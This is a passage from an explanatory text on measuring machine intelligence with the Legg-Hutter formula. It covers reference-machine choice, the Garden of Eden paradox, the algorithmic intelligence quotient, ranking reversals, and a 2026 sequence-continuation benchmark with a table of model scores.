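Even with the rewards fixed, the way we add them up can hide differences between agents. Alexander and Pedersen's *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* uses total rewards between −1 and 1. Every environment has an opposite with its rewards negated, as in Alexander and colleagues' battery of extended environments. A reference machine is *symmetric* if it always gives an environment and its opposite the same complexity. Alexander and Hutter showed earlier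 that any agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0 on a symmetric machine, because its scores in each environment and its opposite cancel out.

On a symmetric machine, the programmer's lookup table in the game with 1,000 positions therefore scores 0 if it doesn't use its rewards, however good its moves are. A learner that uses its rewards can score higher. But the programmer could easily avoid the zero score by adding a line that checks the sign of the first reward and picks one of two tables.

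Alexander and Pedersen's paradox uses an environment they call the Garden of Eden. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the start and loses 1 the first time it takes a forbidden action. All other rewards are 0, so its total is 1 if it never takes that action and 0 otherwise. One agent takes the forbidden action with probability 1% on each turn, and another with probability 99%. After 100 turns, the first has kept its reward with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the second with probability 10^(−200). But over infinitely many turns, both are certain to take the forbidden action, so each has an expected total of 0.

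Alexander and Pedersen construct a reference machine on which the Garden of Eden has a complexity of 1 bit, its opposite has a complexity of 2 bits, and every other environment has the same complexity as its opposite. If an agent ignores its rewards, the contributions of the other environments cancel out, and its score is (1/2 − 1/4) times its expected total reward in the Garden of Eden. Both agents therefore score 0, although one resists temptation far better. An agent that never takes the forbidden action scores 0.25.

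They solve this with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. The more careful agent then gets a larger infinitesimal score. Stopping after 100 turns would also separate the two agents, with scores of about 0.09 and almost 0, but somebody would have to choose the number of turns. The paradox shows that agents with equal scores may not be equally good. It needs a very unusual machine, so it doesn't show that such ties are common.

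### From the formula to a test

Anyone who wants to compute a score has to settle all these conventions. Legg and Veness did so in a computable approximation called the *algorithmic intelligence quotient*. Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that writes a random value. The test generates random programs, lets the agent interact with each one, and averages the rewards. The average needs no explicit weights, because each extra bit in a program's length already halves the chance of drawing that program.

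Legg and Veness allow each environment 1,000 computation steps per turn and discard programs that exceed this limit. About 90% of programs stay within it. Rewards range from −100 to 100, and each trial has a fixed number of turns with no discounting, because discounting would give the least weight to the later turns, when the agent has learned the most. They run every program twice, once with the sign of its rewards flipped, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of 0. To compare two agents, they use the same sample of programs for both, so that neither scores higher just because it got easier environments.

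The result is a real test, but it measures something narrower than the original definition does. An environment that needs 1,001 steps to respond doesn't count. The agent remains outside its environment, as in the original.

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score differently, to justify treating intelligence as a continuum from human level, through systems that outperform large organisations of experts, to AIXI. They say they don't mean the score literally. Their argument doesn't depend on exact numbers, so they can leave most of the conventions open. They acknowledge that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and suggest training on data from many interesting sources as a remedy. They also warn against comparing AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison is with the model's training algorithm, or between the trained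 model and an AIXI that has seen the same data.

### Which rankings survive

If any reference machine is allowed, the choice of machine can reverse almost any ranking of policies. Leike and Hutter show how to build an environment where any chosen policy scores higher than a rival. The environment repeats a history that both policies could produce, up to the first point where they act differently. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 at every step if the agent acted there as the chosen policy does, and 0 otherwise. Swapping the two policies gives an environment where the rival scores higher. For each of these environments, some reference machine gives it nearly all the weight, so the choice of machine can reverse the order of any two deterministic policies that behave differently in some ordinary environment. Only policies that behave the same in all ordinary environments are certain to tie.

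Limiting how far reference machines may differ guarantees the ranking of two agents only when their scores are far apart. Suppose rewards are never negative and switching machines changes no environment's complexity by more than c bits. The switch can lower one agent's score by up to a factor of 2^c and raise the other's by up to the same factor, so the leader is certain to stay ahead only if its score is more than 4^c times its rival's. That is more than four times for c = 1 and more than a million times for c = 10.

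A better approach is to state the weights for which a ranking holds. B beats A whenever the first environment's weight is less than the third's plus twice the second's. Anyone with reason to believe this condition holds doesn't need the exact complexities. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment we include, and better in at least one, it ranks higher under any positive weights.

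Some recent evidence suggests that large differences can remain after a moderate change of reference machine. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses small language models as reference machines and asks other models to continue sequences, such as a list of Mediterranean countries in clockwise order. A question's difficulty is the number of bits in the smallest hint that lets the reference model continue the sequence, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the model then writes. A hint has more bits when the reference model finds its words less probable. For example, a 40-bit hint followed by 1,024 tokens gives a difficulty of 50 bits.

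Hernández-Orallo tested twelve models against three reference machines. The table gives the difficulty, in bits, at which the estimated success rate of some of these models falls to one third. (The Claude Opus and Fable entries used a fallback to reduce refusals.)

| Model tested | Qwen3-14B as reference | Qwen3-8B as reference | Phi-4 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 190 | 283 | 178 |
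| Claude Opus 5 | 182 | 266 | 177 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 171 | 244 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 165 | 238 | 174 |
| GPT-5 nano | 131 | 219 | 131 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 105 | 153 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94 | 160 | 125 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 13 | 9 |

The same six of the twelve models rank in the top six on all three machines, and the same two always come last. Models ranked close together can swap places. Gemini 3.8 Flash is ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on both Qwen machines but behind it on Phi-4, and Claude Haiku 4.5 beats Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only on Qwen3-14B. The numbers are less stable than the order, especially for Qwen3-8B. Its hardest usable question had a difficulty of 190 bits, so the figures above that in its column are extrapolations.

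All three reference machines are language models, two of them from the same family, so they differ far less than universal machines can. There were also few usable questions, between 32 and 51 depending on the machine. The models being tested only had to continue sequences, so a wrong answer couldn't damage or trap them. A ranking of agents that act in the world could be much more sensitive to the weights.
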